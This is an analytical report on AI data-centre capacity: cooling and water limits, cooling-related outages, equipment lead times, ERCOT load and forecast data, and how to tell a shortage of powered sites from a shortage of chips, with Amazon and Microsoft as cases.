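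A claim that a hall is "ready for liquid cooling" also needs to include how much heat per rack the hall can remove. The same bank expects racks of more than 1.5 MW by the end of 2030. A coolant unit that now serves ten racks would then be too small for one, so a hall that counts as ready today may not be able to cool the chips of 2030.

### Water

Evaporative cooling is cheap but uses a lot of water. If evaporation removes all the heat, each megawatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 cubic metres, or 390 US gallons. At 100 MW of heat, that is about 940,000 gallons a day. Operators also have to drain some water to stop minerals building up. If they let the minerals concentrate to four times their original level, draining raises water use by a third, to 1.25 million gallons a day.

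A permit for 1 million gallons a day would therefore limit these towers to rejecting about 80 MW of heat, however many fans they had. The permit's daily maximum matters more than its annual total. A site that uses dry coolers for most of the year and evaporates water only in hot weather can use little water over the year but still need a large supply on days when the town's demand is also high.

ServerNews' *В очередь за холодом* repeats a claim that America's AI data centres can use as much water on a hot day as New York City. The city uses roughly a billion gallons a day. By the same arithmetic, using that much water for cooling would remove 80 GW of heat, four times the facility power of all 96 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list, some of which don't use evaporation. The claim is therefore too high for the AI sites running today, though it might fit a much larger future industry.

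Cooling without evaporating water usually uses more electricity. Epoch AI notes that air cooling tends to have a higher peak PUE. If peak PUE rose from 1.2 to 1.3, a 100 MW connection would support 77 MW of computers instead of 83 MW. A developer with plenty of power but little water might accept that loss, while one with plenty of water but little power would prefer evaporative cooling towers.

### When cooling fails

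In May 2026, temperatures rose in a single Amazon Web Services data centre in Northern Virginia and some hardware lost power, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status messages. EcomCrew's *AWS Outage Knocks Out Coinbase, FanDuel After Virginia Data Center Overheats* reports that engineers detected the problem at about 5:25 pm Pacific time on 7 May and restored cooling to its previous level at 1:50 pm the next day, more than 20 hours later.

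CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By 'Thermal Event'* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was among the customers affected, and that its disruption lasted roughly seven hours. AWS restored power to some of the equipment within hours, but it also had to bring more cooling online. For part of the outage, a lack of cooling kept some of the computers off, even though the site had chips, customers and a grid connection.

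Cooling can also fail in cold weather, for reasons that a count of cooling towers wouldn't reveal. In November 2025 an outage at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted markets run by the exchange operator CME Group for more than ten hours. The data centre's owner, CyrusOne, blamed staff and contractors for not following the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Carrier Management (2025) adds that the site was about two decades old and didn't automate critical functions.

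The clearest AI case is Stargate Abilene, where winter weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. The article reports only two buildings running AI workloads, so it is unclear how much computing stopped. Losing both would have removed about 206 MW of IT power, based on the average of 103 MW per building in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

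Cooling equipment may also age faster at AI sites. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), based on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, reports that rapid swings in power use are making cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. The article doesn't measure how much cooling capacity has been lost as a result, but its findings are a reason to record working as well as installed cooling capacity.

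### Orders and lead times

For a phase under construction, the basic indicator is installed cooling divided by planned IT power. Cooling is expressed as the IT power it can support on the design day. Equipment on order should be listed separately with its delivery date. A ratio of 60% is normal halfway through construction, but it is a warning sign if the phase opens in three months and the remaining chillers won't arrive for eight.

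Cooling equipment arrives much sooner than the slowest electrical equipment. *Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight, puts worldwide lead times for chillers, air handlers and cooling towers at about 20 to 43 weeks in 2026, with signs of modest improvement. The table gives its North American figures and an older claim about coolant distribution units.

| Equipment | Lead time | Date and source |
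|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment generally | About 26 to 40 weeks | First quarter of 2026, Linesight |
| Modular cooling, assembled in a factory | About 38 weeks, up from 32 in 2024 | 2025 onwards, Linesight |
| Coolant distribution units | About a year from some makers | 2025, a rival maker's chief executive |
| Large generators, for comparison | About 100 to 105 weeks | 2025 into 2026, Linesight |

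If first-quarter lead times still hold, cooling equipment ordered on 4 December 2026 would arrive between early June and mid-September 2027. The owner would then have to install, connect and test it. A developer that orders chillers and generators together should get the chillers roughly 14 to 18 months before the generators, so cooling tends to delay a project when the equipment is ordered late, the design changes or installation is difficult.

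In Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*, the chief executive of LiquidStack, which makes coolant units, said demand for them was four to five times supply and that some competitors needed a year to deliver. This claim deserves less weight because he had an obvious interest in making it, and LiquidStack had just doubled its US manufacturing capacity. A buyer in late 2026 should ask for a new quote.

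Some buyers evidently expect shortages. ServerNews reports that an unnamed customer agreed in 2026 to buy $4 billion of cooling systems from Modine by 2029, with guaranteed factory capacity from 2027. The customer is paying $165 million in advance, about 4% of the total, to help Modine expand its factories. The deal could lengthen the wait for other Modine customers if the expansion falls behind, but it may also add supply that wouldn't otherwise exist. Experts cited in the article claim that cooling already determines when AI campuses open, but Linesight's lead times don't support that as a general rule, because generators take more than twice as long as cooling equipment.

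### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Outsiders rarely see a site's equipment orders, but they can often see its cooling from above. Epoch AI uses that equipment to estimate a site's power:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, such as an air-cooled chiller or an evaporative tower.
2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans and the space each unit takes up.
3. Estimate the heat each unit can remove, using relationships that Epoch AI derived from the specifications of hundreds of products.
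4. Convert the total to IT power and then to facility power.

The last step uses two formulas:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead, which allows for heat from power supplies and lights, lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

Estimating cooling capacity from a count of chillers requires knowing their size. The air-cooled chillers in Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2026) range from 300 to 850 tons of cooling (one ton is about 3.5 kW). Removing 100 MW of heat would take 95 of the smallest or 34 of the largest, not counting spares. The number of fans on a chiller helps to indicate its size.

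Epoch AI checked its tower model at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute is equivalent to one cooling-tower ton, or 4.396 kW. (This ton is a quarter larger than a chiller's because a tower also has to remove the heat from the chiller's compressor.) The calculation is:

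**144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons; 48,160 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW**

The two results differ by less than 1%, but both are nominal capacities. The convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by only 8°F, the same flow would remove 169 MW. Most of the permitted flow is recirculated, so it doesn't measure the site's water consumption. At 212 MW, about 1,400 gallons a minute would evaporate, around 1% of the flow. Treating the flow as consumption would therefore overstate water use about a hundredfold, or nearly eightyfold once drained water is included.

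The check also doesn't establish how much power the computers use. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would support at least 175 MW of IT power, yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each of the three operating buildings, or 237 MW in total. Spare towers could explain part of the gap, as could a nominal rating above the towers' capacity on a hot day. The close match with the permit therefore supports estimating tower capacity from the fans, but estimating IT power from tower capacity needs other evidence.

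### How wrong the estimate can be

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on its operating conditions. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value.

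Those results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. The model's overall margin of error for IT power is a safer guide, with about 80% of sites falling within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error, as when Epoch AI mistook Fairwater's air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building. Evaporative towers remove far more heat than air-cooled equipment for the same flow of air. At Omaha, the model's estimate is about 15 MW per large fan, so a hundred such fans would give an estimate of 1.5 GW.

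Water records could also have revealed the mistake. Removing 1.5 GW of heat by evaporation would take about 14 million gallons of water a day, not counting water drained from the towers. A site without a water supply on that scale can't be running 1.5 GW of evaporative towers at full load.

Even if an analyst identifies the type of chiller correctly and estimates its capacity well, installed chillers show only that the site is nearly ready to remove that much heat. The chillers may still need to be connected and tested, and the site may still lack utility power, coolant pipes to the racks, or chips. At the Nebius campus in New Jersey, the first building had its full set of chillers by April 2026, but they were cold when a thermal drone surveyed them in June.

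Missing chillers are stronger evidence. If a building's design puts its chillers outside and none are there, it can't run a substantial load, whatever its owner has announced. An analyst first has to rule out indoor cooling and designs such as AWS's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

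## How much of the capacity is used

Realised utilisation is the share of a stated capacity that is in use. A phase can have power, cooling and computers and still draw little electricity. Its owner might then report high or low utilisation, depending on the numerator and denominator used, so a percentage means little unless both are stated.

### Six ratios with one name

Companies, utilities and researchers use the word for at least six different ratios.

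| Ratio | Who can measure it | Normal value | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energised ÷ contracted power | The operator and its utility | 20–40% at CoreWeave, which is growing fast; near 100% at a company that has stopped signing contracts | Late connections, but also new contracts |
| Highest observed load ÷ approved power | The utility or grid operator | 43–65% for large loads in Texas | Half-filled halls, spare capacity, oversized requests |
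| Average ÷ peak load (load factor) | Anyone with the meter data | About 85% for a server that trains AI models without a break | Uneven demand, or switching off when power is expensive |
| Chips running ÷ chips installed | The operator | Should be above 90% at a settled site | Faults, repairs and testing |
| Chip-hours sold ÷ chip-hours available | The cloud company | No common definition, so no reliable norm | Weak demand, or gaps between customers |
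| Useful arithmetic ÷ the chips' theoretical maximum | The team running the workload | Roughly 30–50% for large training runs | Chips waiting for data from memory or from each other |

A low value of the first ratio may only mean that a company is signing contracts quickly. Between the third quarter of 2025 and June 2026, CoreWeave added roughly 0.9 GW of active power and 0.8 GW of contracts, which doubled its ratio to about two-fifths. If it had signed another 4 GW of contracts, the ratio would have stayed at about a fifth, with just as much power switched on. The megawatts added each quarter are therefore a better measure of delivery. Neither figure measures how heavily CoreWeave's computers were used, because "active" power isn't metered load.

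Cloud companies have the most freedom in how they count chip-hours. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, of which 20,000 are waiting for power and 5,000 are under repair. Customers have rented 73,500 of the other 75,000. The company can truthfully advertise 98% utilisation, although customers are renting only 73.5% of its chips. Some of those customers may also leave chips they reserved idle. The 98% figure is good evidence that the company has few working chips left to rent, but it doesn't show how many chips can't run yet.

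Multiplying ordinary values can produce a very small number. A hypothetical campus has a contract for 500 MW.

| Stage | Power | Share of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | 500 MW | |
| Energised | 300 MW | 60% |
| Highest load so far | 240 MW | 80% |
| Average load | 180 MW | 75% |

The average load is 36% of the contracted power, but this doesn't indicate a fault. The utility will energise the other 200 MW next year, as agreed, the owner is still filling the last hall, and the computers seldom all draw their maximum power at once. Of the installed chips, 95% are running. Customers have bought 90% of the available hours on those chips, and their software achieves 40% of the theoretical arithmetic rate. Multiplied together, these shares show that customers use about 34% of the installed chips' theoretical computing capacity.

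Multiplying all six ratios would count some idleness twice, because an idle chip also lowers the average load. Leaving out the load factor avoids this and gives 60% × 80% × 34%, or about 16%. The campus therefore does about a sixth of the arithmetic that 500 MW of chips could do in theory. Faster construction could raise the first two shares, but only better software or networking would raise the 40% by much.

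### Approved and observed load in Texas

ERCOT publishes the best public data on how much of their approved power large customers draw. In its March 2026 update, the highest loads of the month totalled 3,883 MW, or 43% of the 9,042 MW approved to energise. In its April table, the observed load was 5.9 GW, or 65% of the 9.1 GW approved. The approved totals are almost the same, so the difference must come from how ERCOT counts the load.

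| Update | Approved | Observed peak | Share | Period in which each site's peak could fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 3,077 MW | 2,528 MW | 82% | Any time |
| December 2023 | 3,188 MW | 2,432 MW | 76% | Any time |
| February 2026 | 8,876 MW | 3,998 MW | 45% | That month |
| March 2026 | 9,042 MW | 3,883 MW | 43% | That month |
| April 2026 | 9.1 GW | 5.9 GW | 65% | Any time |
| June 2026 | 8,926 MW | 3,966 MW | 44% | That month |

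The April figure uses each site's all-time peak, while the March figure uses only its peak for that month. The difference of about 2 GW is load that sites drew at some time but not in March. The March figure is better evidence of current use, and the April figure is better evidence of how much load the sites and their connections can handle.

Differences in when the sites peak within the month explain very little. ERCOT reports that the sites' highest combined load at any one moment in March was 3,801 MW. This is 98% of the sum of their separate peaks for the month. The March update is dated the 13th, so it covers less than half the month, but the figures for February and June are nearly the same.

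The missing 2 GW probably has several causes. Some cryptocurrency mines may have closed or may be converting their buildings for AI, and some sites may have reached their record during a brief test at full load. Monthly peaks for each site would show which of these happened, but ERCOT publishes only totals.

The March update labels its figures "March 2025", almost certainly a typing error for March 2026. The previous edition, dated 25 February 2026, labels its figures "February 2025", so ERCOT seems to have updated the month in each edition but not the year. The March edition also correctly describes both of its peaks as slightly lower than February's, and ERCOT says the monthly figure represents load that it believes "is now operational".

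The older figures also need care. The October edition of ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2023) put the observed peak at 2,528 MW, but the December edition put it at 2,432 MW. ERCOT described the total as the sum of each load's maximum, whenever it occurred. Such a total can't fall for a fixed group of sites, so ERCOT must have removed some sites, corrected its data or looked back over a limited period.

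Even so, the share on this basis has clearly fallen since 2023, from around 80% to 65%. Approved power has nearly tripled since then, and many of the newer sites have had little time to fill up. In a boom, the share can be expected to fall even if each site fills as fast as earlier ones did.

Part of the Texas grid's safety margin depends on large sites using less power than ERCOT, the grid operator, has approved. Data centres can disconnect suddenly when the voltage dips, and Woodfin (2026), in *System Operations Update*, gives 3,200 MW as the most load that ERCOT's grid can safely lose at once. In June, ERCOT (2026) identified four groups of large loads that could together exceed this limit during a fault. None of the groups currently draws enough power to do so, but they could if every approved site ramped up fully.

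### Mines that switch off

Cryptocurrency mines make the Texas figures harder to interpret. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists 3,700 MW of observed load from mines and 1,400 MW from data centres in February 2025. The total of 5,100 MW exceeds the 3,883 MW that ERCOT observed at approved sites in March 2026. The list may include mines that connected before ERCOT began approving large loads, or mines may have cut back since then. In both cases, mines probably account for much of the load in ERCOT's totals.

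Cryptocurrency mines can stop at short notice and do so when electricity is expensive. According to Butler, the sharpest cuts come from June to September. Texas bases part of large customers' transmission charges on their demand at the grid's peak in each of those months, so a mine that guesses the right moment and switches off lowers its charges for a year. Mines cut less on summer days when nobody expects a peak. In other months they respond mainly to price spikes, often in the evening as solar output falls.

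ERCOT assumes that in summer, cryptocurrency mines drop to 70% of their usual load at 2 pm, 50% at 3 pm and 15% from 6 pm to 10 pm, then recover by midnight (Lamb and Morris, 2025, *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*). If they run at full load for the rest of the day, they average about 75% over 24 hours. In the evening, 3,700 MW of mines would draw about 555 MW.

These cuts lower a mine's average load but not its monthly peak, because the mine still runs at full power on most nights. Price response therefore can't explain much of the gap between 43% and 65%, unless some mines stayed off for the whole month. It has a much larger effect on load factors and on demand at the grid's busiest hour, so an analyst studying how much of their capacity AI sites use should remove the mines from the data before calculating either.

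According to Butler's presentation, data centres connected in the competitive part of the Texas market had approval for 2,805 MW in February 2025. This part of the market excludes many towns and cooperatives that run their own utilities. The highest load ERCOT had observed from these data centres was 1,397 MW, or 49.8% of the approved amount. The slide gives the "highest utilization" as 50.20%, but that is the unused share.

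### Metered load at 54 data centres

Peak demand doesn't show how much energy a site uses. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues studied energy use in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a joint project by ERCOT and the consultancy DNV completed in February 2026. They analysed meter readings from 54 Texas data centres. Each site's readings run from the start of its service to 31 August 2025, a period of between one and almost six years.

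The sites drew an average of 20% of their approved power in their first 1,000 days, and this rose to 30% by 2,000 days. A site approved for 200 MW would average 40 MW for almost three years and reach 60 MW after about five and a half. Rosenberg and colleagues add that sites seldom reach their approved maximum or the capacity companies advertise.

Slow starts explain only a small part of this. Data centres took a median of zero to 88 days, depending on their type, to start running computers after first receiving power. The mean was 19 to 281 days, so a few sites must have taken much longer than the rest. Even 281 days is less than a third of the first 1,000 days. Most of the unused power must therefore come from sites that had started but were partly empty, had asked for more power than they needed, or ran unevenly.

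The increase from 20% to 30% is weaker evidence about AI sites than it looks. Only sites that first received power by March 2020 could have reached 2,000 days before the data ended, and those sites were planned for older kinds of computing. If newer sites fill faster because their owners have customers waiting, 20% would be too low for them. The study also covers mines, which lower the average when they switch off.

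Epoch AI's estimate for AI data centres is far higher, at 60–80% of capacity. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI divides by the data centre's capacity, while Rosenberg and colleagues divide by the approved size of its grid connection. If a site has built only half the capacity its connection allows and uses an average of 30% of its approved power, it uses 60% of its built capacity. The rest of the difference is probably because Epoch AI covers large AI campuses and its figure is an estimate rather than a meter reading.

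Data centres also use little of their capacity when demand on the grid peaks. Rosenberg and colleagues put them at 3.3% of ERCOT's peak demand in 2025. With a peak of about 85 GW, that is 2.8 GW, a little over a quarter of the 10.2 GW of data centres and mines they count as installed that year. They expect data centres' share of peak demand to reach 9.2% by 2035, when they forecast 48 GW of installed capacity. Adding up installed capacity would greatly overstate how many power plants Texas needs to meet peak demand.

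ERCOT's audit of data centres could produce a newer figure from many more sites. The figure would be most useful if ERCOT reported cryptocurrency mines separately and grouped the data centres by age.

### Why a full site still averages less than its limit

Even a data centre full of busy chips doesn't always draw its maximum power. Newkirk and colleagues report that servers training large AI models average 70–80% of the manufacturer's rated maximum power. Their model uses a server with eight H100 GPUs that averages 7.3 kW and peaks at 8.5 kW, so its load factor (average power divided by peak power) is 86%. This is above 70–80% because the peak in the model is lower than the manufacturer's rating. If 7.3 kW is 70–80% of the rating, the rating is between 9.1 and 10.4 kW.

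The site's power system has to cover peak demand, which is about 106 MW of IT power for 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 of these servers. Newkirk and colleagues add cooling for very hot hours and a 5% margin, which brings the design load to about 131 MW. With every GPU training around the clock, IT power would average only about 91 MW. At an average PUE of 1.1, the whole facility would draw 100 MW, or 77% of its design load.

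An average of 77% at such a site is therefore not evidence of spare capacity. The owner could add more chips only by lowering the peak, for example with batteries or software that limits power, or by accepting a smaller margin. A site that answers users' requests will probably average less, because it receives more requests at some hours than at others.

Power draw is also only a rough guide to useful work. A GPU waiting for data from another GPU still uses electricity, and so does one repeating work lost in a crash. Two sites that both average 100 MW could therefore complete very different amounts of training. Meter readings can show that chips are on, but only the team running the workload can tell how much of the arithmetic was useful.

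### How ERCOT discounts requested power

Grid operators have to forecast demand years ahead, and they know that customers will use less than they request. Forecasting became harder for ERCOT after a change in Texas law. Lamb and Morris explain that ERCOT must now accept a utility's word that a project is viable, even without a signed contract. A utility executive gives this assurance in an "officer letter", and ERCOT has little data to check it against.

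ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) responds with three adjustments, all based on recent projects:

- **A delay of 180 days.** This was the average delay, measured from the date originally requested, for projects due in service from 2022 to 2024.
- **A cut to 49.8% for data centres other than mines.** ERCOT compared each site's highest load with the megawatts requested, for data centres due in service in the same three years.
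- **A cut to 55.4% for projects with only an officer letter.** This was the share of such projects due in 2024 that had energised.

ERCOT's transmission planners use a different version, which counts all contracted load in full and drops the delay (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). The table shows how many megawatts each version counts for a 100 MW request.

| Request for 100 MW | General forecast | Transmission planning |
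|---|---|---|
| Data centre with a contract | 49.8 MW | 100 MW |
| Data centre with an officer letter | 27.6 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Other large load with a contract | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Other large load with an officer letter | 55.4 MW | 55.4 MW |

The 27.6 MW figure is 100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8%. It is an average over many projects and would be a poor forecast for any single project, which either gets built or doesn't. Counting contracts in full makes sense for transmission because the lines must be able to carry all the power the customer is entitled to draw.

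ERCOT's adjustments lowered the 2030 forecast for total Texas demand from the 208 GW reported by utilities to 138 GW, according to Utility Dive. The consultancy Ascend Analytics forecast 120 GW for the same year after allowing for delays, but it used ERCOT's 55.4% as its success rate, so its lower figure does not independently support ERCOT's discount.

ERCOT describes the 49.8% as the average across sites, but dividing Butler's totals, 1,397 MW by 2,805 MW, gives the same figure. Averaging the sites' percentages and dividing the totals can produce very different results. If nine sites of 50 MW each reach 80% of their requests and one of 550 MW reaches 20%, the site average is 74%, while the group as a whole reaches 47%. The group figure is the right one for forecasting total megawatts, but a few very large sites can dominate it.

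The 49.8% also comes from young data centres. In February 2025 they were at most about three years past their planned opening, and some had only just opened. Many were presumably still filling up, so applying the same percentage to demand in 2031 assumes that use will stay at this early level. The meter readings suggest that use rises with age, but that older sites remain well below their approved power.

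The 55.4% figure counts some late projects as failures. Haesler says ERCOT checked the 2024 projects in February 2025. A project due in December 2024 that ran 180 days late would have opened in June 2025, so ERCOT would have counted it as not energised. The general forecast also applies the 180-day delay, so it penalises lateness twice. A fairer test would give every project the same time to open after its due date, as a conversion rate does.

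Haesler also describes the percentage differently, as the share of "the project's load" that was in service. If that meant megawatts actually drawn, multiplying by 49.8% would subtract the same unused power twice. The forecast report says the figure is the share of loads energised, not the megawatts consumed, so the multiplication is probably sound.

### The 2026 forecast

ERCOT had to reconsider its method in 2026, when its unadjusted forecast became implausible. Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a preliminary peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. The 2032 figure is more than four times the 85.5 GW peak that ERCOT used for comparison. ERCOT offered the state's regulator two ways to reduce the forecast.

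One was a new realisation rate for data centres and mines. ERCOT would check how many of the projects that utilities had reported in 2025 and expected to energise by 1 March 2026 had done so. Woodfin lists grid measurements, satellite images, connection records and ERCOT's own tracking of loads as the evidence. This is a stronger check than a utility's letter, but it would measure only whether a project had energised, not how much power it used. Neither the proposal nor Woodfin's presentation gives the resulting percentage.

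The other option, which ERCOT preferred and the regulator chose on 18 June, was to count the projects that qualified as base load in Batch Zero. ERCOT argued that it would build transmission for those projects anyway, so the forecast and the grid plan would match. The choice also tied the forecast to the delayed Batch Zero classifications, and in July ERCOT (2026) was still using the discounted large loads from 2025 as a placeholder. Later that month, Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported that demand was set to double by 2032, which is less than half of what the preliminary forecast implied.

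Even a forecast that counts only the better projects needs a discount, because data centres may draw less power than they request. If Batch Zero's 66.4 GW of base load came entirely from data centres that peaked at 49.8% of their requests, they would draw about 33 GW. A transmission planner may still need to allow for 66.4 GW, but the lower figure, or something close to it, is better for estimating how many computers will run in Texas.

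Vegas says that from 2027 the forecast will include only large loads with a signed connection agreement. This should remove many speculative projects. It will also mean that forecasts from before and after the change can't be compared directly, so a fall in forecast demand between 2026 and 2027 would not show that developers had lost interest.

### Finding the cause of low use

A site may draw 40% of its approved power because it is new, has a cautious operator, has broken equipment, or is short of chips or customers. An analyst needs a second measurement to tell these causes apart, since the ratio is the same in each case.

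| Possible cause | Second measurement | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The site is still ramping up | Monthly peak load since energisation | It rises steadily, in line with the agreed schedule |
| The owner holds spare capacity for reliability | Hall space in use, and the electrical design | The halls are full, and the unused power matches the planned reserve |
| Equipment has failed | Chips running ÷ chips installed, and repair logs | Load fell suddenly, and many installed chips are off |
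| Chips are missing | Racks installed ÷ rack positions ready for use | Powered and cooled positions are empty |
| Demand is weak | Chip-hours sold ÷ chip-hours available | Working chips have no customers, and rental prices are falling |
| The site responds to power prices | Hourly load compared with hourly prices | Load drops when prices spike and recovers afterwards |

Suppose two campuses each have approval for 200 MW and a peak load of 90 MW. The first has had power for eight months, and its monthly peak has risen from 20 MW to 90 MW, so it is almost certainly ramping up. The second has had power for four years, and its peak has stayed at 90 MW for the last two, so time alone is unlikely to raise it.

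The next step at the second campus is to count the racks. If the installed racks need only 90 MW including cooling, the computers may be fully used, and the owner either lacks chips or asked for a larger connection than the site needed. Empty rack positions with working power and cooling would point to missing chips. If there are no finished halls for more racks, that would suggest the owner never built the rest. If the racks need 180 MW, half of the equipment is idle, and the owner's repair logs and sales records can show whether the chips are broken or unsold.

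Outsiders can rarely get the last two records, but they can look for indirect signs, such as a sudden drop in load after a reported outage, or a cloud company cutting prices while its chips are still new. These signs are weaker evidence than the owner's data, because a company may cut prices to win customers from a rival even when its sites are nearly full.

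## Telling a shortage of powered sites from a shortage of chips

An owner can find out why a campus uses little power by counting its racks. Nobody can do that for a whole industry, so outsiders have to work from delivery times, prices, company accounts and the occasional leak. Four explanations could fit what they find:

- **Too few powered sites.** Companies have chips but nowhere to run them, because power, cooling or halls are late.
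- **Too few chips.** Finished halls have power and cooling but no computers.
- **Both.** Chips and sites run out together, so more of either one alone would add nothing.
- **Too little demand.** Customers don't want all the computing that owners could supply.

The table gives the reading to expect from each indicator in each case.

| Indicator | Too few sites | Too few chips | Both | Too little demand |
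|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time for new chip orders | Short, once buyers postpone orders | Long | Long | Short |
| Undeployed chips | Rising faster than purchases | Only those in transit | Only those in transit | Rising, or installed but not rented |
| Chip rental prices | High | High | High | Falling |
| Vacancy in powered halls | Very low | Rising | Low | Rising |
| Premium for early power | High | Low | High only for buyers that have chips | None |
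| Idle energised megawatts | Few, unless cooling is the limit | Many | Few | Many |

Almost every indicator, taken alone, has at least two possible explanations. Undeployed chips can pile up because sites are late or because there is too little demand to rent them, and powered halls can stand empty for lack of chips or customers. Combining indicators narrows down the cause much better. When chip rental prices are high, a growing stock of undeployed chips suggests too few powered sites, while empty powered halls suggest too few chips.

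### Why high rental prices don't settle it

The price of renting a chip depends on how many chips are running and how many customers want them, not on why the other chips aren't running. In a hypothetical market, customers would rent 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, and 10,000 fewer for every 50 cents added to the price.

| Case | Chips the sites can run | Chips delivered | Chips running | Price per chip-hour |
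|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few sites | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | $4 |
| Too few chips | 90,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | $4 |
| Both | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | $4 |
| Too little demand | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | $1 |

The price is $4 in all three shortages. Someone who knew only the price might order more chips, which would be useless if 30,000 were already in storage.

In the last row, owners would rather rent out their chips for $1 an hour than switch them off, because the electricity for an H100 costs only about 9 cents an hour at $70 per MWh. Weak demand should therefore lower rental prices before it leaves chips idle. As with rents for halls, prices in new contracts are the ones to watch.

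The rental price of a chip can also fall while demand is growing fast, because a newer chip may offer the same computing for less. If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour and a new chip that does 2.5 times as much work rents for $4.80, the new chip offers an H100's worth of computing for $1.92, and owners of H100s will have to lower their price. A useful price series would therefore keep the chip model, contract length and region fixed, and would also give the price per unit of computing across all models.

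### Amazon's stored racks

The best-known evidence of a shortage of sites comes from internal Amazon emails from August that Business Insider reviewed in October 2026. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August through a process called Early Rack Receipt, and around $3 billion more each month for the foreseeable future.

AWS used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre but can now take them before the site is ready, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). People with direct knowledge told Business Insider that some AWS data centres had room for more racks but no power for them, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). At least one team had no clear way to move its incoming racks into data centres.

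IBTimes UK reports that Amazon's spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will be installed, and said the company tracks these assets. Amazon also disputes that it has no plan for installing the racks, according to Ekonomim's *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor*.

Some headlines turned the $5 billion into the value of racks in storage. It is the value that AWS expected to receive in one month, and some of those racks may have gone straight into use. The amount in storage depends on how long they wait:

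**Value in storage = value received per month × average months in storage**

At $3 billion of racks a month, an average wait of two weeks would leave about $1.5 billion of racks in storage, which would be ordinary logistics. A three-month wait would leave $9 billion, and a one-year wait would leave $36 billion, which would indicate a serious shortage of sites. The emails show that some racks were waiting for power, but not how long they waited.

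At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion of computers per GW of IT power, each month's $3 billion of racks would need about 115 MW, slightly more than one building at Stargate Abilene. AWS would have to bring that much new capacity online every month to keep its stock of racks from growing.

The pace is likely to rise. In August, AWS and NVIDIA announced plans to install another two million GPUs during 2027 and 2028. If those GPUs used as much power as the ones in a GB300 rack, they would need 3.9 GW in total, or about 164 MW more each month, before counting other IT equipment. Newer models may well need more.

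Amazon is short of construction workers as well as grid power, and connection queues wouldn't show delays caused by the labour shortage. Infobae reports that Prashant Kalyanaraman, an AWS infrastructure executive, told his team that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in west Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers. They would live on site for the two or three years that a project takes.

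Early Rack Receipt is also evidence that chips are scarce. Ekonomim links it to Amazon's wish to secure limited supplies of NVIDIA racks before its rivals do. A company that could get racks at any time would have little reason to pay for them months early and store them. The warehouses are therefore consistent with both a current shortage of powered sites at Amazon and a fear that chips will be hard to get later.

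### Microsoft's late suppliers

Microsoft's spending is a second, more public case. In July 2026 the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capital spending in the quarter to September. It spent $45.2 billion (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Jonathan Neilson, its head of investor relations, attributed the difference to other companies delivering cloud capacity late, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*.

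On the earnings call of 28 October, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also lowered the forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that she attributed the cut to delays in "GPU-as-a-Service contracts" that had pushed some capacity into the second half of the fiscal year. Mint calls this the 2026 forecast, but Microsoft's fiscal year runs to June 2027.

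Late buildings can lower Microsoft's capital spending figure because it includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft records the cost when the lease begins, so if a supplier hands over a site three months late, the spending is recorded three months late too, even though neither side has cancelled anything.

But a delay within the fiscal year shouldn't change the total for the year. The forecast fell by $5 billion, so Microsoft must have either moved some spending beyond June 2027 or reduced its plans elsewhere.

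The $5 billion cut is only 3% of the forecast. At Epoch AI's full cost of $38 billion per GW of IT power, it would pay for about 130 MW, roughly the size of one building at a large campus. The true figure could be lower because lease payments also include the supplier's profit.

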